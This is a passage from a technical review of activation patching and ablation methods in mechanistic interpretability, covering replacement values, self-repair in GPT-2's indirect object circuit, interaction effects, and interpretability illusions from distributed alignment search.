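Counterfactual prompts did best every time, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts had an advantage because the benchmark also used them for the evaluation. They also tested a model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the selected connections directly. The mean scored 0.78, the optimal constant 0.77 and counterfactual prompts 0.73, where 1 is a perfect score. This is one small model and the differences are modest, but the result suggests that the large gap in GPT-2 comes mostly from using the same replacement in the search and the test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP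 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark has since become a community competition. A shared test makes search methods comparable, but only for the replacement value it uses.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaces activations with their means, and reports that this gives much more complete circuits than patching from another prompt. This makes sense, since activations from a matched prompt carry everything the two prompts have in common, so the circuit can leave out the parts that compute it. The paper acknowledges that replacing activations with means is an easier test than inserting activations from varied text.

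Work in 2026 has found both large and small effects of the ablation method. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A common test of such circuits keeps every outgoing connection of their components, including those the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. But in Miller and colleagues' experiment, testing individual connections gave the higher score. Extra connections can carry useful information or push the model towards the wrong answer, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction.

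Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much less sensitivity to the replacement value. They removed circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, replacing activations first with zeros and then with means. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97, and the paper's main conclusions held under both. One likely reason is that they replaced only the circuit and kept the rest of the model. A faithfulness test keeps the circuit and replaces everything else, which is most of the model's components.

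Those two tests can also disagree about the same heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a proposed circuit in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with another set of heads. With everything else set to zero, the other set preserved more accuracy than the circuit in several languages. However, removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that setting everything else to zero had also disabled heads that normally interfere with the task.

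The choice of replacement can moderately affect a ranking of individual heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which also measures heads after disabling others, gave more stable results.

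*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes this comparison a routine part of the experiment. It measures the effect of a fixed set of selected heads by removing them and by patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit will be correct under every method. Keeping the heads fixed matters because repeating the search with each replacement value would change both the circuit and the test at once.

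## Why patching one component at a time can mislead

Patching a single component measures its effect while the rest of the model is in one particular state. That effect can differ a lot from what the component contributes in an ordinary run. Later components may change their output in response to the patch, and a head's output may matter only when another head is performing its usual function. Researchers first noticed the problem in the indirect object identification circuit, which is still the best place to study it because so much is known about its heads.

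### The heads in the indirect object circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
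| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
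| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The team found the last group by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they removed the three they knew of all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write "Mary" into the output, and the team labelled the eight strongest backup name movers. In an ordinary run, only four of the eight behave much like name movers. An experimenter who removed the name movers and looked only at the logit difference would have concluded that they hardly matter.

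A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while missing the backup heads. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without any backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. They therefore added a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The simpler circuit easily failed this test. The 26-head circuit passed when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a targeted search found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, which is large compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. So even this circuit leaves out something the model can use.

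### Self-repair

The general name for this behaviour is self-repair. When an experimenter removes one component, later components change and make up for part of the loss, so the measured effect of the removal is smaller than the component's own contribution.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how later layers compensate when an earlier layer's output is replaced. It tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when nothing else changes. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it ought to be at least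 as large, because later layers also lose an input they might need.

Disabling one attention layer often caused a later one to increase its contribution. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the model in these experiments was trained without it.

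Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They defined it as

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would still rank highest even if their measured effects were greatly reduced. That is reasonable for typical heads, but not for the name movers, where the repair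 was almost complete.

Some of the apparent repair involves no takeover at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation layer divides it by a smaller number, S′ instead of S, and all the remaining contributions grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. More than a third of the expected loss has disappeared, though no other head or MLP block has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this mechanism offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. The replacement value also affects how often the divisor shrinks. For one late head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head contributed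 most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time with resampled values and every time with zeros.

Components that oppose each other can also create the appearance of repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70% repair, but nothing has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that behave this way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the heads responsible for apparent self-repair often oppose each other already in the unmodified model. In the name task, this was true of all seven heads that responded to ablation as the paper predicted. The layer-by-layer cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues reported also occurs in ordinary runs, but it is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

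If a head triggers a counterweight, a small ablation effect is a fair estimate of the head's contribution minus the counterweight's opposing effect, but if the head has a backup, the same small effect badly understates what the head does in an ordinary run. The ablation score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### A pure effect and an interaction

In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the result of a patch depends on the rest of the model. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. M(a) and M(a′) are the outputs of the component under test on the two prompts, and Y is the score, such as a logit difference. There are four possible runs:

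| | Component's output from the clean prompt | Component's output from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model starts from the clean prompt | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Rest of the model starts from the corrupted prompt | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) |

Noising compares the two runs in the top row, and denoising compares the two in the bottom row:

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

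Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect leaves

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus the interaction, INT, which measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because everything that bypasses the component keeps its corrupted value.

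Two toy circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda show how large the interaction can be. Each has two parts, A and B, which both carry the necessary information on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one. The experimenter patches A and scores the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Circuit | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | Noising | Denoising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
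| Either part suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both parts are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two components, A and B, can each produce the answer on their own. Corrupting only A has no effect on the output because B still supplies the answer, and the same is true in reverse. An experimenter who relied on noising, which corrupts one component at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If A and B are both needed, denoising has the same problem, because restoring only one leaves the other corrupted.

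Adding up single-part effects also fails to predict the joint effect. In the circuit that needs both parts, corrupting either A or B lowers performance by 1, and corrupting both also lowers it by only 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a milder version in GPT-2 small. Corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) lowered the logit difference by 1.21, and corrupting induction head 5.5 lowered it by 1.08. Corrupting both lowered it by 1.79, which is 0.50 less than the sum, as one would expect if 8.6 relies on information from 5.5. Two early MLP blocks showed the opposite pattern in the task of completing a range of years. Ablating them separately lowered performance by 0.37 and 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum, because each block had partly compensated for the loss of the other.

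### Why the choice of corrupted prompt matters

A simple formula shows what makes the interaction large. Suppose the component outputs a single number m, the rest of the model supplies a number r, and the score is their product. Then

INT = mr − mr′ − m′r + m′r′ = (m − m′)(r − r′).

The interaction is zero if m or r is the same on both prompts, and halving both differences reduces it to a quarter. If the score were the sum m + r, there would be no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove more generally that, in a transformer, the interaction is at most the product of the change in the component's output, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the greatest curvature of the later computation between the four runs.

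Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions, so that noising and denoising rank the heads in nearly the same order. The measured rank correlations fit this:

| Task and model | What differs in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | The two names change places | 0.919 |
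| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.15 |

The drop from 0.919 to 0.509 is the best evidence that the prompts affect the result, because only the corruption changed. The fall to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium must have another cause, since the corruption stayed the same. The cause may be more curvature in the larger model's later layers, or a task spread over more heads.

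Choosing closely matched prompts reduces the interaction but can also hide part of the mechanism. When the two names were swapped, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. When three unrelated names were used instead, induction head 5.5 ranked second. The swapped prompt still repeats a name in the same position, so a head that signals the repetition probably has nearly the same output on both prompts.

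Tests on artificial models may miss the problem entirely. Several benchmarks for circuit discovery use small transformers compiled from known programs. These transformers usually keep each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method can do well on these models without handling interactions.

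### Neither ranking finds the whole circuit

If noising mixes a head's pure effect with an interaction, one possible remedy is to rank heads by the pure effect alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads both ways on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the name task, using three unrelated names for the corruption. The table gives average effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets.

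| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |

Noising makes name mover 9.6 look like one of the most harmful heads in the model, although it copies the correct name. Denoising ranks the three name movers highest but misses most of the heads that determine where the name movers attend. Noising ranks all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them that high.

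Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that denoising fails because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for these nine heads to detect. Another reason is probably that the corrupted prompt contains neither of the two names that the score compares. Even if a restored induction head leads the name movers to the right position, they will copy an unrelated name from there, and the logit difference will barely change. The pure effect is therefore a head's effect in a model that is otherwise processing a different sentence, and is no closer to the head's true importance.

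The sign of the interaction is useful but ambiguous. A negative value suggests redundancy, and the four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative values. But for three of these four, removing the name movers changed the backup head's effect by no more than 0.02. Other backup heads changed much more, which no score for a single head could have predicted. Head 10.2 went from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

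*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses such changes to search for backup heads. It ranks heads by how much their effect grows once the name movers are removed. With the model intact, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time. This rose to 94% after the name movers were removed. The method works well here, but the researcher has to know in advance which heads to remove.

Patching a large group of heads can have less effect than patching only some of them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their outputs on the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they replaced only the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads, it fell by 4.75. Patching all the heads reduced the logit difference less than patching the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

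The other 118 heads explain the gap. With the circuit intact, replacing their outputs lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they were contributing to the correct answer. With the circuit also replaced, replacing them raised it by 1.08, so they were now pushing towards the wrong name. If the unpatched model scored about 3.56, as in the original study, replacing all the heads brings the logit difference close to zero, as expected from a model with no information about either name. Replacing only the circuit leaves it at about −1.2, a clear preference for the wrong name.

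Testing every combination is impossible. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets.

### Why single patches can leave an interaction undetected

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching single components at different strengths and looking for departures from a simple sum can fail to detect interactions, however many patches one runs.

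Here is an invented example. Head A outputs a number a, which is 2 in the clean run. Head B reads it and outputs b = a/2, so b is 1. Two theories describe how the model's score depends on the two heads:

- Theory 1: score = a + b
- Theory 2: score = a + b + (a − 2)(b − a/2)

| Experiment | a | b | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B respond | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
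| Patch B only | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Patch both | 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The theories make the same predictions in the first three rows, and would do so even if the experimenter chose other values for those rows. When only A is changed, B follows, so b − a/2 stays at zero, and when only B is changed, a − 2 stays at zero. An experiment must control both heads to distinguish the theories.

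Patching one component at a time leaves more undetermined as the number of components grows. A formula with terms up to the third power has 10 coefficients for two heads and 56 for five. If each head responds linearly to the ones before it, patching them one at a time can determine only 7 of the 10 coefficients and 16 of the 56, leaving 30% and 71% undetermined. Real connections aren't exactly linear. Kadu and colleagues prove that a normalisation layer can hide only terms of the fifth power or higher in a simplified two-part case, and that attention's softmax hides none.

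In trained models, the problem is therefore more that single patches give weak evidence than that they give none. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs, each on a pair of attention blocks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches could in principle distinguish all formulas up to the third power. But in 171 runs, the interaction that single patches were most likely to miss was more than ten times as visible, by mean square, when both blocks were patched together. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the runs and have not yet repeated it on new ones.

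### The four-point test

The direct solution is to run the missing experiments. Write Y(u, v) for the score when an upstream head A outputs u and a downstream head B outputs v, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. Kadu and colleagues calculate

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

T is the amount by which B's effect changes when A moves from its clean output to u. In the example above, Theory 1 gives 7 − 5 − 5 + 3 = 0, because B's effect is 2 whether A's output is clean or u. Theory 2 gives 9 − 3 − 5 + 3 = 4, because B's effect is 2 when A's output is clean and 6 when it is u.

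They applied the test to the 12 pairs formed by the four S-inhibition heads and three name movers of the indirect object circuit. Three prompts gave 36 combinations of prompt and pair, of which 31 passed a check that the patches moved the score enough to analyse. For each of these, they tried 256 settings of the two heads' outputs. In the median case, the name mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, measured as a root mean square over the settings. The largest change at any single setting within a case was typically 17.4%.

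The team then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The average change had to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. Both conditions held in all eight templates. The limits were fairly generous, because the team set them after seeing the first results. The logit limit was more than ten times the value already observed, and 1% of the full range is about 6.5% of a typical effect.

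The replication also compared the S-inhibition heads with four early control heads that have no claimed role in the task. The team had required at least 90% of the measurements in each group to exceed ten times the computer's rounding error. All 281 measurements on the circuit's heads did, but only 111 of 268 on the control heads did, so the comparison failed. Kadu and colleagues therefore do not claim that interactions are larger in the circuit than elsewhere. They treat the whole result as exploratory because their plan required every criterion to pass. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

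A formula with terms up to the third power, fitted only to single patches, could not replace the missing runs. Its predictions differed from the measured values of T by a median of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero.

### Large interactions and a small one

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction for name mover 9.9 nearly as large as its pure effect, while Kadu and colleagues found a change of under 3% for a group of pairs that includes the same head. The results don't conflict, because the two studies changed different things.

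Vaidyanathan and colleagues switched everything around the name mover to another prompt, while Kadu and colleagues changed only one upstream head. The bound on INT means that a smaller change around the name mover allows only a smaller interaction. Kadu and colleagues also set the name mover's output directly. S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and so what they write. Wang and colleagues identified that route by patching only the path from the S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries. Because the four-point test fixes the name mover's output, it blocks this route and measures only how the rest of the model combines the two heads' outputs.

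When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted S-inhibition head 8.6 and let negative name mover 10.7 respond, the effect of 10.7 halved, from −1.25 to −0.62. So the outputs of two heads can add up almost perfectly at the tested connection while the output of a downstream head still depends heavily on an upstream one. A researcher who wants to reuse a head's measured effect needs to say whether the prediction concerns how outputs add at that connection or how one head responds to a change in another.

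### A checklist for patching studies

Kadu and colleagues end with recommendations for reporting, which in brief are:

- State which kinds of mechanism are under consideration, and how the activations will be summarised, before using any scores to adjust either.
- Save the internal activations that each patch produces as well as the scores, since they determine which explanations the experiment can tell apart.
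- Use the same range of patch strengths when comparing two designs. In 105 of the 185 runs, patching both blocks together seemed to miss something that single patches could detect. Matching the ranges reduced this to 9.
- Check a fitted model against new joint patches before relying on its error bars.
- Run the four-point test before claiming that an effect carries over. Measure the rounding error too, and call a comparison unresolved if either group fails to clear it.
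- Choose statistical units that suit the design, such as heads, prompts or templates, because many patches on one prompt are not independent.

The four-point test needs two more scores per setting than single patches provide. This takes little compute for one connection, but testing 256 settings for each of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of heads would take more than five million extra runs per prompt.

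## Interventions that push the model outside its natural states

A patched or steered activation is often a vector that no ordinary prompt would produce. The steering vectors that Shih and colleagues tested, for example, were far longer than the change in the model's own activations between prompts. Later layers may produce the expected answer from such a vector through a route the model never uses on ordinary inputs. The experiment then seems to confirm a hypothesis about the model's mechanism, although it shows only one way to change the answer.

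A patch that replaces only part of an activation can push the model outside its natural states, even when it uses values from a real run instead of very long vectors, zeros or noise.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the problem in a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes a number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines those with the weights (0, 2, 1):

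h = (x, 0, x),

y = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

The output therefore always equals the input. The first hidden unit carries the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. The second has an output weight of 2 but is zero for every input, so it is dormant. The third alone produces the output.

Patching along a direction replaces only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. For a direction v of length one,

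h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v,

where h comes from the current run and h′ from the other run. If x is 1 in the current run and 5 in the other, h is (1, 0, 1) and h′ is (5, 0, 5).

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

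Patching the first or the second unit alone does not change the output, but patching along their sum changes it from 1 to 5, just as patching the third unit does. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the direction weights the first two units equally, so the patch adds 2 to each. The increase in the first unit has no effect, but the second unit, now at 2, adds 4 to the output. The effect depends entirely on a unit that no input ever activates, though an experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

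The patch changes the dormant unit most when the direction mixes the disconnected and dormant units equally. If the direction makes an angle θ with the disconnected unit and the two runs differ by Δ along that unit, the patch changes the dormant unit by Δ cos θ sin θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals Δ/2.

### Learning which direction to swap

Researchers rarely know in advance which direction to patch. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds one by training. The researcher first writes a simple program that might describe how the model solves the task. For the indirect object task, the program could have one variable that records whether the repeated name comes first or second. DAS then takes pairs of prompts, swaps the part of the activation along a candidate direction, and compares the model's answer with what the program would output if only that variable had changed.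 Gradient descent adjusts the direction to improve the match, while the model's weights stay fixed.

The same procedure can handle several variables. It converts the activation to new coordinates, swaps the coordinates assigned to one variable and converts the result back. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new prompt pairs on which the patched model gives the answer the program predicts.

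The training objective of distributed alignment search (DAS) rewards any direction that produces the right answer, regardless of the mechanism. A hand-picked direction would combine a disconnected part with a dormant one only by chance, but DAS searches thousands of dimensions for a direction that changes the answer. If such a combination works better than the model's own mechanism, training will tend to find it.

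### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. The MLP block of layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov's team trained one DAS direction in the hidden units of this block and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

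The MLP block's output matrix maps its 3,072 hidden units to the 768 numbers added to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. The team therefore split the trained direction into a disconnected part and a part that affects the output. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so there they split the direction into a part that affects the name movers' queries and a part that doesn't.

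The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. At 100%, the preference for the correct name has disappeared, and beyond that it has reversed.

| What the patch replaces | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

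In the MLP block, patching along the trained direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but replacing the whole activation slightly increased it. Without the disconnected part, most of the effect vanished. The three-unit network showed the same pattern. In the residual stream, the first three patches had similar effects. The trained direction there also had a cosine of 0.78 with a direction that the team derived separately, from how the residual stream affects the name movers' attention. But patching along the trained direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole residual stream, so training may have added something to the model's own signal even there.

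The team evaluated the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so memorised examples cannot explain the MLP result. They also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned mechanism, so this is the best evidence that the original direction need not reflect anything GPT-2 had learned.

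Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. The signal passes through the residual stream, so the hidden units of each of these blocks will usually differ between the prompts. Each block's output matrix can also write in practically any direction, including the one that carries the signal. DAS can therefore construct such a direction by combining the difference in the hidden units with a hidden-unit direction that the output matrix maps to the signal.

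The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports a second set of experiments, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The researchers trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole hidden activation did almost nothing. The natural difference between the two prompts' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and only about 0.4 with the rest.

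ROME, a model editing method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by slightly modifying one MLP block's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an intervention along a single direction closely approximates this edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely failed. A successful edit at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact, which fits earlier reports that ROME also works at layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

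### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a model's activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine representation to exclude those directions. A test that penalises a direction for having a disconnected part could therefore reject a correct explanation.

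Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the third unit of the toy network, which both sides regard as the one the network uses to compute its output. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. When they patched with the first part alone, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. This is 20% of the unit's original effect, so the unit would count as an illusion under the test.

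However, the 20% arises because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is only 0.45 long, so the patching formula replaces a fifth of what lies along it. Makelov and colleagues rescaled the part to length one before patching. With that correction, the output is 5 and the working unit passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would widen the gap, but that is wrong for this network.

Even with rescaling, the test is not useful here. The network has a single output, so the connected part of every direction lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line gives 5 for the misleading direction too. We can use the toy network to explain the problem, but not to check whether the test detects it. The test is more informative in GPT-2 because the MLP block has 768 outputs.

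Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They interpret the MLP direction's low success rate as a failure to find anything, since it changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, while GPT-2 solves the task about 92% of the time. In their own replication, the residual-stream direction reached 70%. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can leave behaviour unchanged. For example, the logit difference halves if the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

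That example doesn't describe GPT-2's behaviour on this task very well. The logit difference starts at about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall reduces the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33:1 to roughly 6.5:1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would reverse the answer. The effect is real, but few researchers would claim to have located a variable on the basis of 4.2% interchange accuracy, so this direction would probably not have misled anyone who reported both scores.

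The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Wu and colleagues note that each direction was trained and evaluated on the same single pair of facts, and only had to make the model return the other prompt's answer. DAS could easily overfit in that setting. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, which acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

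The remaining disagreement is about which parts of a model an explanation should refer to. Both sides accept that the toy network can also be read as holding copies of the input that cancel, as in x − x + x. Under a rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates, the misleading direction plays the role of the working unit. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the direction is simply a fact about a distributed representation. Makelov and colleagues reply that the same rotation in a transformer would have to mix numbers from the MLP block with numbers from the residual stream. They regard such components as meaningful units because the components do different kinds of work.

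They cannot rule out that the MLP block in layer 8 contains two signals that cancel in ordinary runs. But they find it unlikely that every MLP block between two communicating components would contain such a pair, and the experiment with random weights supports this view. For a researcher who wants to know which components GPT-2 relies on, the MLP direction is misleading whatever one calls it. They advise running DAS on the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass it at that token position, and checking the result against more than the model's final answer.

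### Mappings that can fit any program

DAS normally uses a linear change of coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently flexible non-linear invertible map can match any neural network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that the activations still distinguish the different inputs.

Flexible maps trained on language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task, which those models cannot solve. A perfect score therefore shows only that the map was powerful enough to do the task itself.

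In Pythia models, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. The map's complexity may therefore be informative, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy. Their result does not apply to linear maps, but the problem in the three-unit network can still occur with them, since both that network and the patch are linear.

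### Harmless and harmful divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how often interventions push a model outside its natural states and when this matters. They found clear differences between natural and altered activations for mean-difference patching, DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstructions. (This is a different team from the Grant and colleagues who studied robot-control models.)

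This is common because combining coordinates from different natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it. For example, patching the third unit of the toy network gives (1, 0, 5), a state that no input produces because the first and third units are equal on every input. This mismatch is harmless because the first unit is disconnected. They call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, or if it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Which label applies depends on the claim being tested, since a divergence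 that leaves the final output unchanged can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step.

Their example of a hidden pathway uses the same formula as CAA. A small network sorts activations of four numbers into classes A and B. Three hidden units process the activation, with negative values set to zero:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5),

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

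The score is their sum, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B activations gives the last two rows of the table.

| Input | Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
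| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both inputs to class A. For the first input, the whole score comes from u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations. Anyone who looked only at the classification would take this as confirmation that the vector represents class A.

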